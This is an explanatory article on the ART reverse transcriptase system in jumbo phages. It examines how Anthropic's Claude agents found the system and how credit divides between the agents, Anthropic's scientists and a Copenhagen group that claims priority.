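# Who discovered the ART enzyme system? Dividing credit between Claude agents and human researchers

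## What Anthropic announced and what had been found

Array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART, are a group of enzymes whose genes lie in the DNA of certain viruses that infect bacteria. Each enzyme's gene sits next to a second gene and a run of repeated DNA, and ART also refers to this whole arrangement. The name dates from 23 September 2026, when the American AI company Anthropic published the post *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). The post reported that the company's model Claude had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues released the same day, describes a search through 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. The searchers were agents, copies of Claude that each received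 a goal and tools and worked through many steps without a person prompting them. The report's six authors all work at Anthropic.

Biologists and journalists soon disagreed about how much Claude and Anthropic's scientists had each contributed to the discovery, and whether a group in Copenhagen had seen the same thing earlier. Much of that disagreement depends on exactly what Anthropic found.

### Phages, reverse transcriptases and repeats

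A bacteriophage, or phage, is a virus that infects bacteria. According to the Innovative Genomics Institute's *Huge phages are everywhere*, it injects its DNA into a cell and takes over the cell's machinery to make more phages. Most phages that biologists have studied in the laboratory have genomes of a few tens of thousands of nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA and RNA. Jumbo phages have more than 200,000. Biologists overlooked them for a long time, partly because the fine filters usually used to isolate phages can hold back large particles. As late as 2017, researchers had published only 93 isolated phages of that size.

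Researchers can now extract and sequence all the DNA in a sample of soil, water or gut contents without growing any organisms, and they deposit the results in metagenomic databases. Yoon and colleagues write that these databases double in size every four years. Searching them for undescribed genes or systems is called genome mining. ART comes from jumbo phages, for which there is a lot of sequence data but few experiments.

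A reverse transcriptase (RT) is an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Cells ordinarily copy in the other direction: they transcribe DNA into RNA, and many of those RNAs then serve as instructions for making proteins. RTs are best known from viruses such as HIV, but bacteria have many of their own, and some of them protect the cell against phages. Mestre, Gao and colleagues, in *UG/Abi*, surveyed one large and varied family of bacterial RTs with defensive functions. (Mario Rodríguez Mestre, the first author, later became the main critic of Anthropic's claim to be first.)

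One worked-out example of how an RT can defend a bacterium is useful for thinking about ART. It comes from research on defence-associated reverse transcriptases in Sam Sternberg's laboratory at Columbia University, reported by the biotechnology news outlet GEN. CRISPR protects a bacterium by destroying the invader's DNA, whereas the enzyme in the Columbia study makes new DNA. This gives the infected cell a gene it did not have before, and the cell stops growing, which leaves the phage without a working cell in which to multiply.

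CRISPR is a bacterial defence built around a repeat array, a stretch of DNA in which similar units recur at regular intervals. In a CRISPR array, the repeats alternate with short sequences called spacers, many of which match the DNA of phages that attacked the bacterium or its ancestors. The cell transcribes the array and cuts the product into short RNAs, each carrying one spacer. Each RNA guides a protein, made from one of the *cas* genes near the array, to any DNA that matches the spacer, and the protein cuts it. Gene editing uses the same mechanism with a guide that scientists choose. CRISPR also made repeat arrays interesting in general, since one array can hold many different guides for a single protein.

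### The three parts of ART

The enzyme is the least new of the system's three parts. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* (2026) reports that the company itself noted that the underlying RT had already been identified. Anthropic's claim is therefore that this kind of RT comes with a particular neighbouring gene and a particular kind of array, and that the three seem to belong together. This is narrower than claiming to have discovered a new enzyme, a difference that someone who read only the headlines could easily miss.

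The RT sits next to what Yoon and colleagues call a dedicated partner gene, whose function is unknown. Bacterial RTs often come with a partner protein, and in some defence systems the partner does the damage while the RT acts more like a sensor or a switch. The partner gene may therefore matter as much as the RT.

The array caught an agent's attention. It consists of units about 200 nucleotides long, roughly three times the combined length of a typical CRISPR repeat and its spacer. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, cites the technical report's range of 3 to 21 copies of the repeat per array. At 200 nucleotides a unit, the arrays would be about 600 to 4,200 nucleotides long.

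Humans chose to look at RTs, and Yoon and colleagues give reasons for the choice. RTs are widespread and already useful, both for routinely copying RNA into DNA in laboratories and for newer methods of genome engineering. In bacteria, the genes for a partner protein and for non-coding RNAs (RNAs that do a job themselves instead of carrying instructions for a protein) often lie right beside the RT gene, so inspecting the DNA around an unusual RT gene offers a fair chance of finding something. Yoon and colleagues also argue that standard software would tend to miss such things because it sorts sequences by features its users chose in advance.

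### The laboratory result

A pattern in a DNA database can be an accident of evolution, a remnant that no longer functions, or an error in assembling the sequence, so Anthropic's human scientists ran lab experiments. Constantin reports that they found the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs.

The other part of the evidence comes from previously published data on a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. Such data are produced by sequencing the RNA from infected cells and counting how many fragments match each stretch of the phage's genome. Fifteen minutes after infection, RNAs from the array made up as much as 8% of all the phage's RNA. Jumbo phages have genomes of at least 200,000 nucleotides, so an array of 4,200 nucleotides would occupy about 2% of the genome or less. The phage is therefore producing far more RNA from this region than its length would predict.

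Yoon and colleagues add that the RNAs appear as discrete units. A long, intact transcript would have given fairly even coverage across the array, so separate units mean that either something cuts the transcript up or each unit is transcribed on its own. The RNA is the best evidence so far that the array does something, because a useless stretch of DNA would be unlikely to produce so much RNA, so early in an infection, in such regular pieces.

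It is still a result about the array and not about the enzyme. In the abstract of the technical report the authors write that the findings suggest "an RT system directed by a repertoire of distinct RNAs". For that to be true, several things have to hold:

- the array must produce distinct RNAs, which the data support;
- the RT must be active, meaning that it really does copy RNA into DNA;
- the RT must work on or with these particular RNAs;
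- the combination must do something for the phage.

Constantin reports that the team had shown neither that the enzyme is active nor that it works on the array's RNAs. The fourth step is also open. The middle two steps, if they hold, could hold in several ways. The short RNAs could lead the enzyme to a target, as CRISPR's guides do. They could also be templates that the enzyme copies, in which case ART might have more in common with the Columbia system than with CRISPR. Or the RNAs might act on the host cell without the RT.

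Gene editing is even further off. 张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统*, a report for the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, is clearer on this than most of the English-language coverage. It says that the researchers think ART is worth investigating as an RNA-guided enzyme, but that the present evidence does not show that it edits genes. The article also lists what Anthropic says experiments still have to establish: what the short RNAs target, what the partner protein does and how the phage regulates the system.

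*Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reported on 29 September that Anthropic's own experts did not know what the system does, and its function was still unknown in early October, a week after the announcement. The experiments needed are fairly ordinary. A biochemist can purify the enzyme, give it RNA and look for DNA. A phage biologist can try to delete the array and see whether the phage still infects its host normally. If the deletion made no difference under any condition tested, the case for an important function would look considerably weaker.

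### How far the likeness to CRISPR goes

Anthropic put CRISPR in the title of its announcement, and the comparison shaped how people heard about ART. The post compares ART to three well-known discoveries: restriction enzymes, which cut DNA at specific short sequences; Taq polymerase, a heat-resistant copying enzyme from a bacterium in a Yellowstone hot spring; and CRISPR, which researchers first noticed as an odd repeat in bacterial DNA. All three became foundations of biotechnology. Anthropic suggests that ART might be at the stage where CRISPR once was.

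According to Constantin, Anthropic says that only a handful of known systems share ART's set of features, and that all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. If ART belongs with them, it might be able to do the same.

This is a reasonable motive for running experiments, but weak evidence about their results. A handful is a small sample, and probably not a random one, because molecular biologists work hardest on systems that look as if they could become tools, and so learn the functions of those systems. ART also differs from CRISPR in important ways. Constantin notes that none of the ART arrays has *cas* genes nearby, and Cas proteins do the cutting in CRISPR.

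TIGR-Tas, another phage system, is a better comparison. Feng Zhang's laboratory at MIT's McGovern Institute found a group of proteins, mostly in phages, whose genes are accompanied by regularly spaced repeats resembling CRISPR. The laboratory named the systems TIGR-Tas and went on to show that the repeat arrays encode RNA guides. The table compares the three.

| | CRISPR | TIGR-Tas | ART |
|---|---|---|---|
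| Where it occurs | Bacteria, and some huge phages | Mostly phages | Jumbo phages |
| Regular repeat array | Yes | Yes | Yes, in units of about 200 nucleotides |
| Proteins involved | Cas proteins | Tas proteins | An RT and a partner of unknown function |
| Array yields short RNAs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RNAs guide a protein | Yes | Yes | Not shown |

ART matches CRISPR and TIGR-Tas in its layout and in making RNAs, but not in the feature that made CRISPR useful. TIGR-Tas shows that ordinary laboratory work can close that gap. It also shows that CRISPR-like arrays in phages were already known by 2026.

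Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing who also co-wrote the UG/Abi survey, looked at Anthropic's material. According to 张, Zhang called it an exciting example of AI agents contributing to biological discovery and said that RNA repeat arrays associated with RTs deserve further study. Zhang endorsed the find as a lead, but the comment adds no evidence about what ART does.

### Anthropic's new laboratory

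The announcement also introduced the life sciences research group behind the work. Anthropic had formed the group in the spring of 2026 and built a laboratory for it, with a single team responsible for everything from training Claude in biology to running experiments. ART was the group's first published result. Days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that the company had quietly set up a wet lab, a laboratory for physical experiments, in the San Francisco Bay Area.

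In August, for *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Anthropic sent Claude's protein designs to two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, which made and tested them independently. For ART, Anthropic used its own lab and supplied the model, the people who set it to work, the bench scientists and the authors. The first account of who did what therefore came entirely from one interested party. This is not improper, and university groups routinely test their own ideas.

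The main events, in order:

- **Spring 2026.** Anthropic forms its life sciences research group.
- **23 September.** Anthropic announces ART and releases the technical report.
- **Later in September.** The first objections appear. *The New York Times* runs an article asking whether Anthropic's AI really made the discovery on its own.
- **8 October.** Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports the dispute for CNN.
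- **October.** The technical report goes up on bioRxiv, a server where biologists post papers before journals publish them.

### Four separate disputes

People who argue about ART often argue about different things, and an answer to one of them may settle nothing about the rest.

Anthropic's announcement is unclear about who did which step. Anthropic wrote that Claude "autonomously discovered" the system, but in the same post described a way of working in which agents collaborate with humans in every step. Both could be accurate if the first refers to the search and the second to the programme as a whole. Settling this requires evidence about each step, from the choice of RTs to the bench tests.

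Mestre told CNN that Anthropic had "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team. If so, the agents could have done everything Anthropic says they did and still have come second. Priority, the recognition for finding something first, depends on dates and on what each group had seen by then, not on how clever or independent the later search was.

The Copenhagen researchers had shared their work with Claude as customers, which raises the question of whether the idea leaked from a user. A leak would be much more serious than coming second, because an agent that had absorbed the idea from a user's conversation would not have found anything. But two groups that search the same public databases can reach the same result independently, so a close match between the findings does not show that anything leaked.

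It is also unclear whether finding the system counts as a discovery. Earlier researchers had identified the enzyme, the partner gene is uncharacterised, and nobody has shown what the system does. Some biologists would call recognising a new arrangement of genes a discovery in its own right, and working out its function a separate one. Others would want to know the function first. How much credit there is to divide depends partly on which view one takes.

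## Checking what the Claude agents did

The search ran inside Anthropic, so anyone judging Claude's share of the work has to reconstruct it from what the company wrote afterwards. Constantin, citing figures from the technical report, says the agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input, running 949 sessions and using 215.6 million tokens. A session is one agent's run from start to finish. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, usually a short word or a piece of one.

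### The prompt and the harness

The campaign started from a single prompt. According to Constantin, the instruction was to find new RT systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026), an Anadolu news agency report in The Express Tribune, describes a high-level prompt to look for unusual examples of RTs. According to 张, the instruction was to find new RTs that deserved attention.

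The small differences between these paraphrases matter. An agent told to find unusual enzymes might look only at the enzymes, while one told to find new *systems* would know from the start to look at the neighbouring DNA, where the partner gene and the array were. If the prompt had mentioned repeats, finding some would have been little more than following instructions. The prompt's exact wording is therefore much more useful than any description of it, including "high-level".

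The same goes for the harness, the software that starts the agents, gives them tools and passes work between them. Yoon and colleagues ran Claude Mythos 5 in instances of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which lets Claude open files, write and run programs, and read the results. Constantin reports that one agent planned and ran each task, a second agent reviewed it, and the agents opened new tasks as they went. Claude therefore set at least some of the tasks itself. But a harness can also include a lot of expert advice, such as which databases to consult or what makes a candidate interesting, and agents given that advice need less judgement of their own.

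The reviewing agents probably improved the work, but they were not independent referees because they ran the same model. Such a reviewer can catch a miscounted repeat or a bug in a script, but is less likely to catch an error the model makes consistently, such as misjudging what biologists already know.

The technical report's figure of about 950 is a count of sessions, although 张's description of about 950 agents working in parallel for 21 hours suggests they all ran at once. Many sessions must have started late, because agents opened tasks along the way. On average, about 44 sessions began every hour, so if a typical session lasted an hour, only about 44 agents were working at any one time. If each task took one working session and one review session, the campaign consisted of about 475 tasks.

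### From 1.9 billion clusters to 19 reports

The table lists the stages of the search, with the counts Constantin gives. The division of labour in the last two columns is partly inferred from the size of the numbers and from how biologists normally do genome mining.

| Stage | Number | What the agents decided | What ordinary software did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 1.9 billion protein clusters | Nothing, since the prompt specified it | Grouped similar proteins in advance |
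| RTs | About 200,000 clusters | How to search, and which matches to keep | Compared the sequences |
| Candidates | 3,564 partner families | What to score, and how | Collected neighbouring genes and computed the scores |
| Reports | 19 | Which candidates deserved a report, and what it should contain | Ran the analyses that the agents asked for |

The agents cannot have read 1.9 billion protein clusters. Their total budget was about one token for every nine clusters, so a program must have made the comparisons. Such programs usually score each sequence by how closely it resembles known RTs. Whoever runs the program chooses the known examples and the cut-off, and both affect what it finds. A strict cut-off misses the most unusual enzymes, while a loose one includes proteins that are not RTs.

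The step from 200,000 clusters to 3,564 candidates changes the unit being counted, so it isn't just a filter. The candidates are partner families, which are sets of related genes that turn up next to RTs. One family can occur beside many different RTs, each of which can have several neighbours. Families are commonly scored by comparing how often they occur beside an RT with how often they occur elsewhere. If a gene is nearly always next to an RT, the two probably work together. This again is counting, which an ordinary program does better than a biologist or a language model.

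The agents narrowed 3,564 families to 19 reports, keeping about one in 188, and this step depended most on judgement. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) relays Anthropic's statement that the agents used their own judgement about which candidates looked interesting. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London, whom Recul also cites, regards this as a real change because an agent took a broad direction and worked out for itself what mattered in the data.

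One success is a poor measure of that judgement. To measure it, a biologist would have to read the other reports, count how many described known systems or plain errors, and check a sample of the rejected candidates for anything as promising as ART. Yoon and colleagues place ART "among the top candidates", which implies that others ranked near it.

Anthropic's publicity used simpler figures than the technical report. The Express Tribune gives about 950 agents, 21 hours, 210 million tokens, more than 200,000 RTs, 3,500 candidate systems and a final 20. Most of these are the technical report's numbers rounded, usually down. The 20 could be 19 rounded up or a slightly different count, but this doesn't affect who gets credit. Writing "200,000 RTs" for 200,000 clusters of RTs is a bigger simplification, because a cluster can contain many enzymes.

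### How much the agents could have read

The tokens average about 227,000 per session, roughly the length of two novels, but only about 1,100 per RT cluster. An RT gene is typically one or two thousand nucleotides long, and an agent examining the neighbouring genes too might open a stretch of 10,000. Language models tend to split DNA into pieces of only a few letters. At two or three letters per token, that stretch would take between 3,300 and 5,000 tokens.

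On those assumptions, the entire token budget would have covered reading the DNA around 43,000 to 65,000 RTs, at most a third of the clusters, with nothing left for planning, programming, reviewing, searching the literature or writing reports. If a tenth of the tokens went on raw DNA, which is only a guess, the agents read about 2% or 3% of the regions. The true share could be lower, because an agent's earlier text goes back into the model at every step, and some token counts include that repetition.

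Code almost certainly sorted most of the 200,000 clusters, and no agent read them closely. The agents "analysed" these enzymes the way a biologist analyses a genome by running a program on it. They deserve credit for that work if they chose and wrote the programs, but it is not close reading on a scale that no human could match.

An even split of the budget among the partner families would give each about 60,000 tokens, enough for an agent to look at several examples and think about them. If the budget were instead split among the 19 candidate reports, each would get more than 11 million.

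A biologist who spent five minutes on each of the 3,564 shortlisted families would need about 300 hours, or seven to eight working weeks. 张 reports Anthropic's hope that this kind of search could reduce weeks or months of expert analysis to hours, which is believable for the shortlist. Five minutes on each of the 200,000 clusters would take one person about eight years, but neither biologists nor agents work that way.

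### The agent that saw the repeats

ART did not come out of the main line of the search. Constantin writes that it came from a side path. An agent was reading the raw DNA beside an unusual RT in a phage genome when it noticed a row of evenly spaced repeats. The agent called the DNA "spectacular" because it could see a tandem repeat array "by eye", in the words that Recul quotes from Anthropic's write-up. (Tandem repeats are copies that follow one another directly.)

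A language model receives DNA as text, not as an image, so the phrase seems to mean that the agent recognised the repetition in the letters themselves, without first running a program that looks for repeats. Models are well suited to this because they learn by predicting the next piece of text, which is much easier if they can detect when a passage has occurred before. People are worse at it, because a repeated unit of 200 letters is hard to spot in a page of A, C, G and T unless the lines happen to break at the right length.

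Noticing the repeats may therefore have been the easy part for Claude. Genomes contain many repeats, and most don't lead to a discovery. The agent also had to judge that this run of repeats, next to this enzyme, was worth interrupting its work to investigate.

It then did roughly what a careful biologist would do. Constantin and 张 both describe the agent counting the units, comparing the find with known families and searching the literature before it filed a report for human review. Each of these steps guards against a different mistake:

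- Counting the units separates a regular array from a couple of chance duplications.
- Comparing known families guards against rediscovering CRISPR or some other familiar system.
- Searching the literature can reveal that someone has already described the arrangement.

The last check is limited because a literature search covers only published work. The same limit applies to Anthropic's conclusion, reported in The Express Tribune, that Claude appeared to be the first to connect the three parts.

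If an agent came across ART on a side path, the enzyme may not have been picked out at each stage of the search, from one of 200,000 to one of 3,564 to one of 19. The scoring may only have brought the agent to the right stretch of DNA. It would help to know what task the agent was on and why it opened that sequence. The enzyme might have had a high score, another agent might have recommended it, or the agent might have been browsing.

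Yoon and colleagues cite the session transcripts as evidence that Claude identified the family by examining its DNA directly. The transcripts are better evidence than a summary that an agent writes at the end, because they record commands and their results in order. If a repeat-finding program had flagged the array first, its output would appear in the transcript before the agent's remark.

### Would ordinary software have missed it?

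Yoon and colleagues treat this moment as support for their argument that standard software misses what its users did not specify. Such software is a pipeline, a fixed series of programs that retrieves relatives of a known component and sorts them into classes. They write that "novelty in such pipelines is prescribed in advance". A human expert can notice something in the data that no one thought to specify, so even systematic surveys end with experts reviewing the results. But there are too few experts to keep up with the databases. If a language model can also notice the unexpected, it can do some of their work.

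The campaign illustrates the argument, because the agents were in effect running a pipeline of their own when they scored partner families. They had decided in advance that an RT was interesting if it had an interesting neighbouring gene. A repeat array is not a protein-coding gene, so a score for partner families would not measure it. An agent found the array when it stopped scoring and read the sequence.

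Programs for finding tandem repeats have existed for decades. Anyone who had thought of running one on the DNA beside every known RT could have flagged the same array, probably in less time and for less money. Software for finding CRISPR arrays might well have missed it, because a 200-nucleotide unit is far longer than a CRISPR repeat, but a general repeat finder would not have had that problem. The agent's advantage was that nobody had to think of searching for repeats beforehand, which is a real advantage but a smaller one than finding something that software cannot detect.

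The agents could notice anomalies only in the sequences they read, and programs selected those few sequences. An equally strange system beside an RT with a low score would have stayed hidden, as it would in a conventional survey. The search still had a bottleneck, though the agents had moved it. Yoon and colleagues set out to learn whether models could supplement manual curation, and the evidence fits that modest aim better than the idea of replacing pipelines.

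A single find doesn't show how often the agents notice real oddities. To measure that, an experimenter could plant known oddities in a set of ordinary phage sequences, then give the same set to the agents, to a conventional pipeline with a repeat finder, and to a few specialists with a fixed number of hours. The comparison should include false alarms, because an agent that flags half of all sequences as remarkable would be of little use.

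### Signals inside the model

In the technical report, Yoon and colleagues present evidence from inside Mythos 5, a kind of evidence that no account of a human discovery could include. They attribute Claude's recognition of the repeats to "specific Mythos 5 internal signals that respond to repeated DNA".

This kind of work is called interpretability. As a model processes text, it produces a very large set of numbers at each step, and researchers search these numbers for patterns that reliably appear when the text has a certain property. To find a signal for repeated DNA, they can give the model sequences with repeats and control sequences without them, such as the same letters shuffled, and see which patterns differ.

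A comparison like that shows only a correlation. To show that a signal causes a behaviour, researchers usually intervene on the signal. They can suppress it while the model processes the ART region and check whether the output still mentions the array. They can also strengthen it while the model processes ordinary DNA and check whether the output describes repeats that aren't there. "Attributable" implies causation, so the weight the result deserves depends on interventions like these.

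The result is mainly about mechanism, but it has some bearing on credit. A model's description of its own reasoning can be wrong, and an agent might write "by eye" simply because biologists write that way. If a signal inside the model responds to the repeats, and the model overlooks them without it, that would be separate evidence that Claude noticed them itself. Together with the log, it would make it hard to argue that a conventional program found the array and Claude only reported it.

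A signal for repeated DNA should also respond to many unimportant repeats, so it cannot explain why the agent thought these ones mattered. It also doesn't explain why the agent was reading that piece of DNA. And it would respond the same way whether the model was seeing the array for the first time or had come across a description of it before.

Researchers could learn more about that last possibility by giving the agent the ART region with the enzyme and the partner gene intact but the letters of the array shuffled. If the agent still reported a remarkable array, it would be drawing on memory. If it saw nothing unusual, that would strengthen the case that it had recognized the original array on the spot.

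### What an outsider can check

Anthropic's account covers both DNA that other biologists can examine and events on the company's own computers. The table separates the two for the main claims about the search.

| Claim | What a check requires | What still rests on Anthropic's word |
|---|---|---|
| A regular array lies beside the RT gene | The phage sequence and a repeat-finding program | Nothing |
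| An agent noticed it by reading the DNA | The full log of that session | That the log is complete |
| The agents had only high-level direction | The prompt and all the instructions in the harness | That these are the versions the agents received |
| Nobody intervened for 21.5 hours | Timed logs of all 949 sessions | That nobody intervened outside the logs |
| Internal signals explain the recognition | Access to the inner workings of Mythos 5 | Nearly everything |

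The biological claim is the easiest to check, and a competent bioinformatician could do it in an afternoon. The claims about autonomy are harder to check, because the vivid remarks "spectacular" and "by eye" are a few words that Anthropic chose from a campaign of 215.6 million tokens. A reader with the whole session could see the hesitations and false starts around them, and whether the agent had been equally excited about leads that came to nothing.

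The code is as important as the logs. Without it, an outsider can show by arithmetic that programs sorted most of the RTs, but can't show who wrote those programs. If the agents wrote them during the 21.5 hours, the sorting was part of Claude's work. If Anthropic's scientists had prepared them beforehand, the agents were running a pipeline that people had built, and Claude's distinctive contribution is limited to the choices it made along the way and the detour that led to ART.

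Even complete records would describe only one campaign, and Anthropic is best placed to know how many others came before it. One success in twenty searches would be weaker evidence of the agents' ability than success on the first attempt. Repeating the search ten or twenty times from the same prompt would show whether the find was typical or lucky. A single failure to find ART would mean little, because agents do not take the same path every time. The runs would have to use Mythos 5 or another model trained before 23 September 2026, because a newer one may have already read about ART.

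## Checking what Anthropic's researchers did

People at Anthropic worked on ART before and after the 21.5-hour search. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes the technical report's passages on this work. The report divides the project into a search phase and a follow-up phase. During the search, the agents ran "without human intervention" and finished by delivering written reports to human reviewers. During the follow-up, "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code".

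The table lists the steps in order. "Inferred" marks a step where no quoted statement identifies who acted, but the surrounding events make it fairly clear.

| Stage | Who acted | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing RTs as the target | The authors | Yoon and colleagues, who write "we chose" |
| Building the harness | Anthropic staff (inferred) | Yoon and colleagues, who write that they deployed the agents |
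| Writing the prompt | Anthropic's scientists | Anthropic's post, in Bot Mutiny |
| Searching, and writing about 20 reports | Claude agents | The technical report, in Bot Mutiny |
| Choosing ART from the reports | Human reviewers (inferred) | Bot Mutiny and 张, who both describe reports going to people |
| Directing the follow-up analysis | The authors | The technical report, in Bot Mutiny |
| Writing and running code for the follow-up | Claude | The technical report, in Bot Mutiny |
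| Laboratory work | Human scientists | Anthropic's post, in Bot Mutiny; 张 |
| Interpreting the results and writing the paper | The six authors, who answer for it (inferred) | The byline of Yoon and colleagues |

### The choices before the search

The study began as a test of the model. Yoon and colleagues reasoned that agents could automate genome mining because it consists of repeatedly collecting, classifying and investigating sequences, and they chose RTs "as a test case". People therefore decided to run the search and chose which enzymes it would cover.

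Choosing RTs narrowed the problem a great deal, because their genes so often have partner genes and non-coding RNAs next to them. Other specialists wouldn't have found the choice especially clever, but it spared the agents many less promising families of enzymes. Researchers could measure its value by running the same harness with a broader prompt, asking for any unusual enzyme system in the database. If the agents regularly turned to RTs on their own, the human choice would deserve little credit.

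Anthropic's researchers also had relevant experience. Three of the report's six authors, Matthew Durrant, Nicholas Perry and Januka Athukoralage, had co-written a 2024 paper in *Nature* on bridge RNAs. These are non-coding RNAs encoded next to an enzyme in certain mobile pieces of bacterial DNA, and they tell the enzyme which two stretches of DNA to join. This arrangement, an enzyme gene with a source of non-coding RNA beside it, is very close to what the agents found in ART. The scientists therefore knew what a promising find would look like, and a short instruction from them could reflect years of work, though this doesn't show that they wrote their experience into the prompt.

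The harness's designers also had to decide that one agent would review another's work, that agents could open new tasks, and when the campaign would stop. The freedom to open tasks may have been important, since ART turned up on a side path. If the harness had restricted every agent to scoring partner families, none of them would have had a reason to read the raw DNA next to an odd enzyme. The agent deserves credit for pursuing that side path, but the designers also deserve some for allowing it.

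Anthropic's short descriptions of the project tend to leave out the human contribution of training Claude. The same Anthropic team trains Claude in biology and runs experiments, so the people who set the agents their task may have helped shape what the model knew about it. How this affects credit depends on the kind of training. A student who makes a discovery after taking molecular biology courses doesn't owe it to the lecturers, and Claude's general knowledge of biology shouldn't count against it either. But if Anthropic had trained the model on exercises that rewarded it for inspecting the DNA around bacterial enzymes, the habit that led to ART would be partly something people had taught it for the purpose, and the training would be more like a detailed prompt than a general education.

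### Who picked ART

The agents wrote about 20 reports, and only ART became the subject of a paper. The scientists probably chose it, because the search phase ended when the reports reached human reviewers, and the authors were in charge of everything that followed. 张 likewise describes an agent submitting the find for people to check.

The agents still had a lot of influence over the decision, because they had already cut about 3,500 candidates down to the 20 or so that the reviewers chose from. Their reports could also steer the reviewers, since a report that describes a stretch of DNA as "spectacular" will get more attention than one that lists gene names. If an agent had ranked ART first and the reviewers agreed, the human choice was mostly an approval. But if ART was seventh on the list and a biologist noticed that the array resembled CRISPR, the biologist made an important part of the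 discovery.

Yoon and colleagues describe ART as "among the top candidates", which doesn't establish whether the agents' report or the researchers' judgment was mainly responsible for its selection. The original reports, with their dates and any scores the agents gave them, would show which it was. So would an experiment in which several biologists who have never heard of ART read all the reports and each pick one to pursue. If nearly all of them picked ART, the report was mainly responsible. If their picks varied widely, that would suggest the choice depended on the particular people at Anthropic.

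### The follow-up and the laboratory

In the follow-up phase, the researchers directed the analysis and Claude did the programming. This arrangement is familiar in biology groups, where a senior scientist asks for a comparison and a bioinformatician makes it. The person who writes the code makes real decisions, such as how to handle incomplete genomes, and can find things nobody asked about. But the scientist decides which questions to ask and when the answer is good enough.

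Credit for some of the evidence for ART depends on who thought of looking for it. One example is the search for the array's RNA during infection by a *Staphylococcus* phage. If one of the authors had that idea during the follow-up, a person was responsible for one of the more persuasive results in the report, even if Claude wrote every line of the analysis. Claude could also have suggested it. The statement that the authors "directed" the work makes the first possibility more likely but doesn't rule out the second, because people who direct work can accept suggestions.

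The division of credit is clearest for the laboratory work. Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic's statement that "all of the lab work is performed by human scientists". It also repeats TechCrunch's quote from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said Claude may one day run laboratory equipment itself, "but we aren't doing that today".

Doing an experiment and designing it are separate contributions, though. An agent could propose which RNA to look for, which phage to use and which controls to include, and a scientist could then carry out the plan. Anthropic's statement covers the handling of tubes and cultures, but not how much of the design came from Claude. Anthropic describes agents and humans collaborating in every step, so it might well have asked Claude for help with the design. The people at the bench would still have had to judge whether a result was real, which often depends on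 practical details left out of written protocols.

### Anthropic's descriptions side by side

Anthropic and Amodei described the division of labour in several ways. The table compares their wording with the technical report's account of the follow-up phase, when the report's authors were in charge.

| Description | Who gave it | Does it fit with the authors directing the follow-up? |
|---|---|---|
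| "only high-level direction from our scientists" | Anthropic | Yes, if their instructions in the follow-up were also broad |
| Scientists' involvement "limited to the initial prompt and the lab work" | Anthropic, in Bot Mutiny | No |
| "Claude-led discovery" | Amodei, in Recul | Yes, if "discovery" means the search |
| "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude" | Amodei, in Bot Mutiny | Yes |
| AI handled only data retrieval, screening and the organising of hypotheses | Anthropic, in 张 | Yes, but it leaves out Claude's code |

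Anthropic's claim that the scientists' involvement was limited to the prompt and the lab work leaves out their direction of the analysis and the choice of ART from the reports. Nobody intervened during the search, but the claim can't be about the search alone, because it includes the lab work, which came afterward. It must therefore also cover the later part of the project, when the scientists directed the analysis.

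Most readers would take "lab work" to mean experiments and conclude that Claude had done all the analysis on its own initiative, even if the writer meant something broader. Biologists sometimes use the term loosely for everything they do to test a lead, including computer analysis. On a similarly charitable reading, the choice of RTs could count as part of the prompt.

The technical report is the better guide where the two disagree. It is more specific, and it gives people a larger role than the publicity does, even though Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing how much its model could do alone. (The authors had some interest of their own in recording that they directed the analysis, since their scientific reputations depend partly on such work. This seems a weaker reason for doubt, because the same report also gives Claude full credit for the search.)

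The phrase "only high-level direction" is harder to assess. It could be literally true of the search, if the prompt and the harness contained nothing more detailed. Whether it is true of the follow-up depends on what the researchers asked for. "Find out whether this array is active" is high-level direction, but "Align these repeats, drop the incomplete ones and compare the result with this family" is not. A scientist working with an agent for several weeks would probably give both kinds of instruction. Anthropic last modified the post on 28 October, a month after the first objections, and the current version still has the phrase.

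Amodei's two descriptions are compatible. "Claude-led" refers to who was in charge. It fits the search, in which agents set at least some of the tasks and decided what to report, but not the follow-up, which the authors led. "Mostly, though not entirely" refers to how much of the work each side did. It is the most careful of the descriptions because it explicitly allows for human contributions, but it doesn't specify how to measure the work. Claude clearly did most of the reading and programming. If the measure is time, the search took less than a day, while the group had existed since the spring and had also used those months to build a laboratory and start other projects. If the measure is importance, the answer depends on how much one values the choice of target and the later experiments.

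Anthropic's post limits the humans' role to the prompt and the lab work, whereas the description in 张 applies the word "only" to the AI. The two accounts nearly fit together, with people at the beginning and end and Claude in between, but neither accounts for the follow-up, when people and Claude worked on the same analysis. Any short summary that assigns each step to one side will describe that phase poorly.

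The title of Yoon and colleagues' paper says that autonomous agents "discover" the enzymes, but the last sentence of the abstract makes the weaker claim that language models can "drive analyses to initiate biological discoveries". The weaker claim matches the order of events in the first table much better, because initiating a discovery leaves someone else to finish it.

### Three outside views

Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin gave the human researchers the larger share of the credit. According to Recul, Finkelstein called AI systems "really good at grunt work" if specialists orchestrate them, and pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

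The claim that experts orchestrated the work holds up well. They chose the enzymes, set up the search, directed the analysis, and almost certainly picked ART from the reports. "Grunt work" accurately describes retrieving sequences and computing scores, which is most of what happened during the 21.5 hours. It is less accurate for the agent that left its task to look into a row of repeats, because grunt work normally means doing what one is told. A supervisor would have called it initiative if a doctoral student had done the same. If nobody intervened during the search, the experts created the conditions for that decision but took no part in it.

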